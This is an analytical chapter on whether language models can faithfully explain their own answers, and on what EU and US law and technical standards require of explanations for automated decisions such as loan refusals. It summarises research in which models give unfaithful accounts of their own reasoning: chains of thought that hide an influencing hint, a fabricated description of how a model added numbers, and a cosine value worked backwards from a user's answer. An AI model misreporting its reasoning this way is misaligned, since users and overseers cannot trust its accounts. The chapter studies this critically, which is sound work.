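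The amount of interpretation needed to turn an internal fact into an explanation varies. An engineer who reads a line of code that refuses everyone in a postcode needs almost none to explain the refusal to an applicant. Explaining a prediction from an attention weight in a recurrent network takes much more, because the hidden state for "waste" may contain information from the whole review. An inside source is therefore evidence that an explanation is true, but that evidence is weaker when the explanation required more interpretation.

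Knowing where an explanation came from also provides evidence that tests on past cases cannot. The lender's letter program passes every test until the model changes, whereas an explanation drawn from the model each time may change with it. An applicant who cannot run tests may have no other evidence, and she would still need someone else to check that the lender had read its model correctly.

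## Do language models explain their own answers?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from all the text so far. If it refuses a loan application and the applicant types "Why?", it will reply in fluent sentences. This reply is a self-explanation, the model's own written account of why it gave its answer. Self-explanations take almost no effort to produce, and they appear to have an internal source because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation. But the source is internal only if the model, when writing the explanation, can draw on the computation that produced the answer.

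### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it cannot. He uses the term "mechanismal explanation" for an account that represents facts about how a prediction came about, such as the model's structure, training data or weights. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the sense usual in XAI, an explanation of an output has to reflect the mechanism that produced it.
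2. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model simply runs again and predicts another text that fits the request.
3. This new run has no access to facts about the earlier one, such as which activations (the intermediate values inside the network) were involved.
4. The new text therefore cannot reflect the mechanism, so it is not an explanation.

Sarkar calls a language model's explanation of its own answer an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the output it is about. He thinks even "rationalisation" suggests more introspection than takes place. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference, in his view. Each may then influence the other, but the explanation is still only more predicted text.

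His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. He hadn't asked how ChatGPT had arrived at the case, but a true account of that would have shown him that it was invented.

Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as mechanismal explanations. Sheh and Monteath would class LIME's output as a post-hoc rationalisation, because LIME only queries a model from outside, without referring to its weights, training data or activations. Unlike a self-explanation, LIME runs the model on altered inputs and calculates its scores from the results, so a model that behaved differently would get different scores. Sarkar therefore needs to distinguish accounts by whether they are based on tests of the model, not by whether their source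 is inside or outside it.

He is less strict when a chatbot cites web sources, and he calls those sources true explanations. A citation helps a reader check an answer, but it reflects how the model produced the answer only if the model used the cited page.

Sarkar's conclusion also depends on requiring a particular source. Suppose the lender switches to a language model that has learned to refuse everyone in the same postcode, and the model generates this explanation for an applicant: "I refused you because of your postcode." The sentence is true, but Sarkar would still call it an exoplanation. He accepts that exoplanations may be correct, but the applicant cannot tell whether hers is.

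### Reasons instead of mechanisms

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) rejects the first step of this argument. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true. People supply such reasons without reporting what their neurons did. A language model can supply them too, by predicting more text from a conversation that now includes its answer. Choi considers the explanation correct if it is consistent with the subject under discussion.

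This is reasonable for many questions. If a model answers that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, most people who ask why will be satisfied to hear that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is its capital. Sarkar similarly concedes that users of programs that write spreadsheet formulas need to know what the formula does, and that an account of the language model that wrote it might only confuse them.

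However, a false reason can also be consistent with the subject. If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode, a low income could still be a consistent reason. Choi contrasts reasons with traces of activations, but the applicant wants to know which facts on her form made a difference. An answer in everyday words can still be true or false of what the model did. Choi's case is purely an argument, so it doesn't show how often language models identify those facts correctly.

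### Does a later run have access to the earlier one?

The third step of Sarkar's argument is less certain than he suggests. A language model calculates activations for every word in a conversation, and its attention mechanisms let it draw on earlier ones when it writes a new word. If the user asks "Why?" in the same conversation, the system still has the activations for the original question or recalculates them. The model can't read its own weights, and it may not use the old activations to describe how it reached its answer. But its design doesn't rule that out, so researchers have to test whether it does.

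In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced computations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they built a more readable substitute for the model, used it to form hypotheses, and tested these by intervening on the original. For the question about Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

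The same study looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct method, and the one taught in schools, but the model had not used it. The model had presumably learned that description from texts in which people explain addition, and had learned to add in a different way.

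Other experiments have found some self-knowledge. In 2024, Felix Binder and his colleagues trained language models to predict facts about their own responses to a prompt, such as the second letter of what they would write. They trained other models on records of the same behaviour. A version of Llama 3 predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, a generally stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour. Llama should not have had this advantage if everything it could report about itself came from its training examples. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. It was also an advantage in predicting responses, which a model might do by starting to produce them internally, without being able to report any of the steps.

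Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports about internal states more directly in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In the successful cases, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

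In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the word's pattern to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. This suggests that the model partly consulted its earlier activations when judging its intentions, which is impossible according to Sarkar's third step. The invented reasons show that such access does not guarantee a true explanation.

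Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald had found no such access in a study of 21 open models published earlier in 2025. They asked the models about grammar and likely words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

The claim that access is impossible is too strong given these results, but they do not show that self-explanations are reliable. A model that can sometimes detect a strong artificial signal may still be unable to report which of twenty facts on a form led to a refusal.

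### Putting internal states into words

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, have direct access to a model's internal state. They consist of two adapted copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it in English. The reconstructor produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair according to how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

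The score measures how much lower the reconstructor's error is than the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Scores for three Claude models ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions are generated from activations, so they have the link to the mechanism that Sarkar finds missing in self-explanations. Šekrst and Geld argue that they can still fail to explain, because a description only has to identify an activation to score well. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and also describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not affect the score, and replacing it with a false claim would lower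 the score only by moving the reconstruction away from the original.

"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates why Texas came up. The intervention that produced "Sacramento" tested what the Texas feature did in the model, which reconstruction does not test.

Some evidence for the argument comes from the method's developers, who removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but among false claims, removing those related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards closeness to the right topic rather than truth. The share of invented details also did not fall during training.

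However, this experiment did not test any claims about what an activation does, so nobody knows how often such claims are false. The argument shows that a good score does not guarantee a true explanation, but many of the explanations could still be true.

The descriptions have led researchers to real causes. In one case, they indicated that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers traced this to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, the descriptions suggested that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the descriptions, calculated how the reconstructed activation changed, and applied that change to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

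The developers recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree, but point out that other methods may not exist in the cases where people most want them. For example, the descriptions may say that a model believes someone is testing it. The descriptions changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more or less realistic, but they would also have changed if the activation recorded only that the prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

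### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model uses its earlier words as input when it continues, whereas an explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot. For example, if a model multiplies two long numbers by writing down partial products and then adding them, the written products are part of the process that leads to the answer.

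A chain of thought can be part of the process that produces an answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". This pushed the models towards answering "(A)", and it and similar tricks reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 chains of thought that supported biased answers and found that only one mentioned the bias, while the rest gave reasons related to the question.

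Those were early models with no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested two models that had such training. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it received the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ. Reasoning that left out the hint may have contained many true statements about the question, but a reader would not have learned from it why the model gave its answer.

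Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and her colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then let the model answer. The answer often changed on some tasks. On others it usually stayed the same, so the model had not needed the written steps. Larger models depended less on their chains on most of the tasks, possibly because they could answer more of the questions without working them out in writing.

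A chain of thought can misrepresent where its steps came from even when the answer depends on it. In the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The researchers found that the model did perform the multiplication, but had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer instead of calculating the cosine.

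*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning written before an answer was less informative than an account written afterwards, in eight open models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers used 5,307 examples, each pairing a picture with a question or statement. They removed one object from each picture with an image editor and measured how much this changed the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The shift was half the sum of the differences, so if the probabilities of three answers changed from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift was 0.3. They then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object.

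Explanations written after the answer were more likely to mention an object when removing it had caused a large shift. Chains of thought sometimes left out such objects and mentioned others that hardly mattered. This may be because a model describes much of the picture before it has an answer, and afterwards selects what supports that answer. Mentioning an object is also a weak form of explanation, since a sentence such as "There is a backpack on the bench" doesn't indicate that the backpack influenced the answer.

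The study also shows how a lenient measure can make explanations look better. A simpler version of the test counts a failure only if removing the object changes the model's preferred answer and the explanation does not mention the object. Suppose the answer changes for 5 of 100 pictures and the explanation mentions the object in 2 of those 5 cases. Only 3 pictures count as failures, so the score is 97%, although the explanation mentions the object in only 40% of the cases where removing it changes the answer.

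### Asking what would have changed the answer

A self-explanation is easier to test if it makes a prediction. A doctor might ask a language model what change would have led it to rate a patient's risk of heart disease as low. If the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough, the doctor can test this without access to the model's internals by entering 110 in a new conversation and seeing whether the rating changes.

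*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in this way. The models judged incomes, house prices and heart disease using two to four facts about each case. The researchers collected each model's judgement on every possible combination of facts to find the smallest change that would have reversed any judgement. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse its judgement.

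When the request did not mention the size of the change, the suggested changes nearly always altered the model's judgement, with an average success rate of 97% on the income task. But they were usually much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house so that it would judge the price to be above $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Those suggestions would have changed o3's judgement, but they show very little about how much a house must change before the judgement changes.

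When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell to 36% on average and around 40% for o3. The table shows the results for o3. "Excess" is how much further than necessary the working changes went, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
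|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, any change requested | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Excess, smallest change requested | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Found the smallest change, any change requested | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Found the smallest change, smallest change requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

An applicant who received one of these minimal suggestions from a lender would often make the change and be refused again. Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons for the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed with every wording, so unstable judgements don't explain most of its failures. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly, so they didn't fail for lack of that ability.

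A more likely reason is that the models did not try to predict their own judgements. In 30 chains of thought from one version of DeepSeek R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own judgements raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning how it would behave in a separate conversation, although Binder's experiments suggest that special training can help.

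Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models succeeded much more often. They asked ten open models to classify film reviews and judge whether one sentence follows from another, then edit each text just enough to reverse their own decision. The correlation between a model's size and how often its edits worked was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, since growing from one billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would already add more than 70 points.

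Differences between the studies may explain much of their disagreement. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models within two families, including some with only about a billion parameters. The smallest of Mayne and colleagues' models whose size is public had 27 billion, so they could not have seen the improvement from very small models to medium-sized ones. The tasks also require different levels of precision. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" will usually reverse the classification of a film review, and Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text had changed, not whether "mediocre" would have been enough. A judgement about age and income can depend on a single year. Larger models may well be better at identifying what matters to their decisions without being able to identify exactly where those decisions change.

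Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they reversed the models' decisions less often. The instruction thus made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) also found that self-explanations did worse than outside tests. Three language models decided whether pairs of records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. The models also scored the importance of each detail and suggested changes that would reverse the decision. Their explanations varied with the wording of the prompt and often failed to reflect what the decisions depended on. Methods that altered the records and reran the model were considerably more trustworthy. One was an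 adaptation of LIME, so the result supports Sarkar's preference for LIME over self-explanations, even though LIME doesn't look inside the model either.

A self-explanation can be a useful guess about how the model reached its answer if someone then tests it. The outside methods need many runs of the model for each explanation, so Teofili and colleagues used self-explanations to decide which details to alter first, then tested those alterations on the model. This reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten while keeping the quality close to that of the outside methods.

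### Acting on a self-explanation

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They call an explanation actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They also make a weaker version of Sarkar's argument about access, concluding only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

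Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the tests that have found self-explanations unfaithful. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output, so they rest on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, change an answer because of a missing comma, or answer from memory after the tester has deleted the evidence. These are good reasons to run a test several times and to include harmless changes for comparison, as Mayne and colleagues did with their 50 wordings, but not to give up such tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that if the answer stays the same without the words an explanation cites, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

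Their advice on using self-explanations seems to conflict with their view of faithfulness. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, and say the value of these arguments does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. If so, it is unclear why self-explanations would have to be faithful.

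An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't give the model's actual basis for its answer. Whether it is safe to act on one depends on what the person relies on. Suppose a language model suggests that a patient has pneumonia and cites a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, but actually based its suggestion on which ward the patient was in. The treatment may still be right. The doctor can safely act on the explanation if they check the fever and the X-ray and decide what they show, because they are then relying on that evidence.

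That condition is hard to meet. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A doctor can also check only what the argument mentions, and it may leave out a test result that points to another illness. Asking for the evidence for and against each diagnosis would help, and Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having several models argue for different views. Sarkar similarly proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The user would then know that the arguments don't describe how the system reached its answer, but could still evaluate them.

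Treating a self-explanation as an argument does not help someone who needs to know what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want to use self-explanations to audit and debug automated systems and to contest their decisions, though they add that high-stakes systems working without supervision need stronger safeguards. Their warning about unfaithful explanations is right for these uses, even when the explanation is a sensible argument.

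Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using a language model to translate the results of another explanation method into plain language. If those results describe a separate system, such as a credit-scoring model, the translation is not a self-explanation, because the information comes from the other method and the language model only rewords it. Anyone with the original results can check whether the translation leaves something out or adds a cause, and Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend building in such a check.

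A lender's staff and its customers need different things from a language model's explanation of its advice. A loan officer deciding whether to follow the advice can treat "her income is too low for this loan" as an argument and check it against the applicant's payslips and the repayments. The applicant needs the model's actual reason, because if her income wasn't the reason, she may find a better-paid job and be refused again.

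## What do laws and technical standards require?

A refused loan applicant in the European Union or the United States often has a legal right to an account of the decision. The main rules differ in how much the account must cover and how readable it must be. Most require it to be true of the decision but don't require the lender to get it from inside the model.

### The European right to an explanation

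The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes about them without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The regulation's only reference to explaining a decision is in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2016 that no right to an explanation existed.

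The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided that it does. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked. The company had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. It went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything else.

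In 2019 a court found that CK could not understand her score from this. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done enough. She went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if nobody could check such information, any company could give false information and the right would be useless.

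The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to release the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. This check would expose many false accounts, but not a false formula that matched every listed score. For example, the invented lender's decisions would contradict the income rule in 30 of 1,000 cases.

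The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. "Procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use words with those meanings where the English version has "logic". The versions also differ over "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "important" in Polish. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary.

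The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must accurately describe the process used. The judges applied this to the contradiction in CK's case, so if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company has to explain how it reached the real one.

They also require the explanation to be presented in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A company cannot meet this requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is too complicated.

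An explanation must therefore be true of the process while leaving out much of it. The judgment requires the explanation to include enough for the person to understand which of her personal data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed.

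An outsider can find such an explanation, so the judgment doesn't require an inside source. Sheh and Monteath, who want introspective explanations for compliance work, would ask for more. The judgment does limit a company's freedom to choose the counterfactual that suits it. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that didn't tell a woman she would have got the loan if she were a man, so it has not made clear that it used her gender.

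### Trade secrets and proof

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot settle the matter in advance, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the applicant receives.

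CK may therefore never see the formula. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for her to verify its accuracy, and the EU Court of Justice's answer includes no such requirement. The GDPR entitles her to an accurate explanation but does not guarantee that she can verify it.

The authority is in a better position because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company, so it can compare the explanation with the system itself. But this helps CK only if the authority investigates. She had reason to complain because her good score obviously contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a false explanation that fits the decision, such as "your income was too low", doesn't have that reason to complain.

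### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, gives the current text. The right belongs to people affected by a decision an organisation made using the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

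Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 covers cases where a person made the final decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after considering a model's recommendation, the applicant may have no claim under the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a commentary arguing that the article may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems. The Court of Justice also broadened the GDPR right in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

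Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but an explanation of the main elements of a decision would normally have to name elements that the decision really had, so a false account would probably not comply. How much of the model the explanation must cover is less clear. A lender might write, "Our system recommended refusal, and our loan officer followed it." This could be a true description of the system's role, but the applicant would not learn about the postcode. The courts would have to decide whether the postcode is a "main element" of the decision.

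Consumer groups want Article 86 read broadly. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from an association of more than 40 national groups, argues that the judgment on Dun & Bradstreet should determine what the article means. One of its reasons is that the GDPR and the AI Act use the same wording. Both use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", which Article 86 doesn't mention.

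BEUC's argument about the purpose of the two rights is stronger. Both exist so that people can use other rights, such as complaining to an authority or bringing a discrimination claim. People can do this only if the explanation reveals what may have been unlawful. If a lender refuses everyone in a poor district but tells an applicant only about her income, she has no reason to ask a lawyer whether the refusal was discrimination.

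### When does Article 86 apply?

Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that Article 86 of the AI Act would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act. For the systems in Annex III, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers AI for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

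Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On this reading, the right has applied since August 2026.

But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Another provision in the European Parliament and Council's amendment favours the later date. If a high-risk system was in use before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An applicant could still argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the amendment did not postpone Article 86. These provisions would give a private lender a good reply,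 and if it never redesigns its model, it might not have to comply even after December 2027.

For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim. French law comes closer than the other laws to requiring an account of the computation, but only for decisions by public bodies. A citizen can ask which data an algorithm processed, which parameters and weights it applied to their case, and what operations it carried out.

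### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower rule for credit decisions, whether a person or a program makes them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons specifically. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must also name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness and so may find the reason implausible.

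The rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough. Lenders generally give at most four reasons, often from a standard list of numbered codes.

The commentary also allows more than one method of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

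| | Length of residence | Existing debts | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 44 | 28 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Average for those who just passed | 20 | 42 | 26 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 10 | 12 | 1 |

The main reason is length of residence by the first method and existing debts by the second. Both factors lowered the score, so both answers are true, but the applicant might respond to them differently. The choice of method matters most when a score has many factors and the letter lists only a few. As with Shapley values, a requirement to name the factors that contributed most doesn't specify how to measure a contribution.

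The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the first, issued in 2022, it wrote that a lender cannot be excused from identifying specific reasons because its model is too complicated. The Bureau added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. Lenders may therefore use surrogates and importance scores, but they are responsible for any errors in them.

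The second circular, in 2023, dealt with the regulation's checklist of sample reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest item if it isn't the real reason. In one of the Bureau's examples, which is very close to our case, an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession. Telling her that her income is insufficient would probably break the rule, even if the lender thinks her profession matters because it is related to future income.

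The Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check whether it is still in effect. The circulars interpreted existing law, and the duty to name the factors actually considered or scored doesn't depend on them.

### Technical standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets it express the important factors influencing its results in a way that people can understand. Under this definition, the factors must have actually influenced the result, and people must be able to understand how they are expressed. But the definition covers a property of the system, so it doesn't settle whether a letter from an explainable system is still an explanation if the reasons it gives are false. The vocabulary also creates no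 duties until a law or a contract refers to it.

Standards bodies have also considered how to measure explanations. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* that an earlier ISO/IEC document names continuity, consistency and selectivity. In machine learning, continuity usually means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations, and selectivity means that removing the features marked as important quickly changes the output. Only selectivity, as described here, tests whether the explanation is true of the model. Continuity depends on the prediction assumption, which doesn't always hold.

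Sovrano and colleagues examined the proposed AI Act, which did not yet contain Article 86. They expected technical standards to be used to certify how explainable a system is. They proposed that any measure of explainability should work for every kind of AI system, suit different users, be open to inspection, and help people assess risks to their rights. They left out truth, which they consider separate from explainability.

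Measuring the two separately is reasonable if someone measures both. If a certificate covered only explainability, a lender could score highly by sending clear, detailed letters that all cite income. Such a certificate would also conflict with the last of their four requirements, because nobody can assess the risk to people in one postcode from letters that never mention postcodes.

### Would "your income was too low" be lawful?

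Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, without using her income, but the lender's letter to her gives her income as the reason. The table assumes that each rule applies to her.

| Text | Must the account be true? | Must it come from inside the system? | Is there a requirement of presentation? | Would it accept the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, about the procedure and principles applied | No | Yes, concise and intelligible | No |
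| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably | No | Yes, clear and meaningful | Probably not |
| Regulation B and its commentary | Yes, about the factors considered or scored | No | Yes, specific reasons | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes, about the factors that influenced the result | Not specified | Yes, understandable to people | No, as an account of those factors |

NIST's framework, which is voluntary, would count the letter as an explanation but find it inaccurate.

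A letter that gives her postcode as the reason would be better everywhere, but the rules differ in what else they require. "Location of residence" might be enough in the United States, where the lender need not describe how the factor counted. Under the GDPR, the lender should also make clear how it used her address, for example by telling her that the same application from another postcode would have succeeded. If the lender sent her the model's code instead, the letter would be true but would still fail the GDPR's requirements for how information is presented.

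None of these rules stops the lender from writing its letters with a separate program that has its own copy of the postcode rule. The letters comply as long as the copy matches the model.
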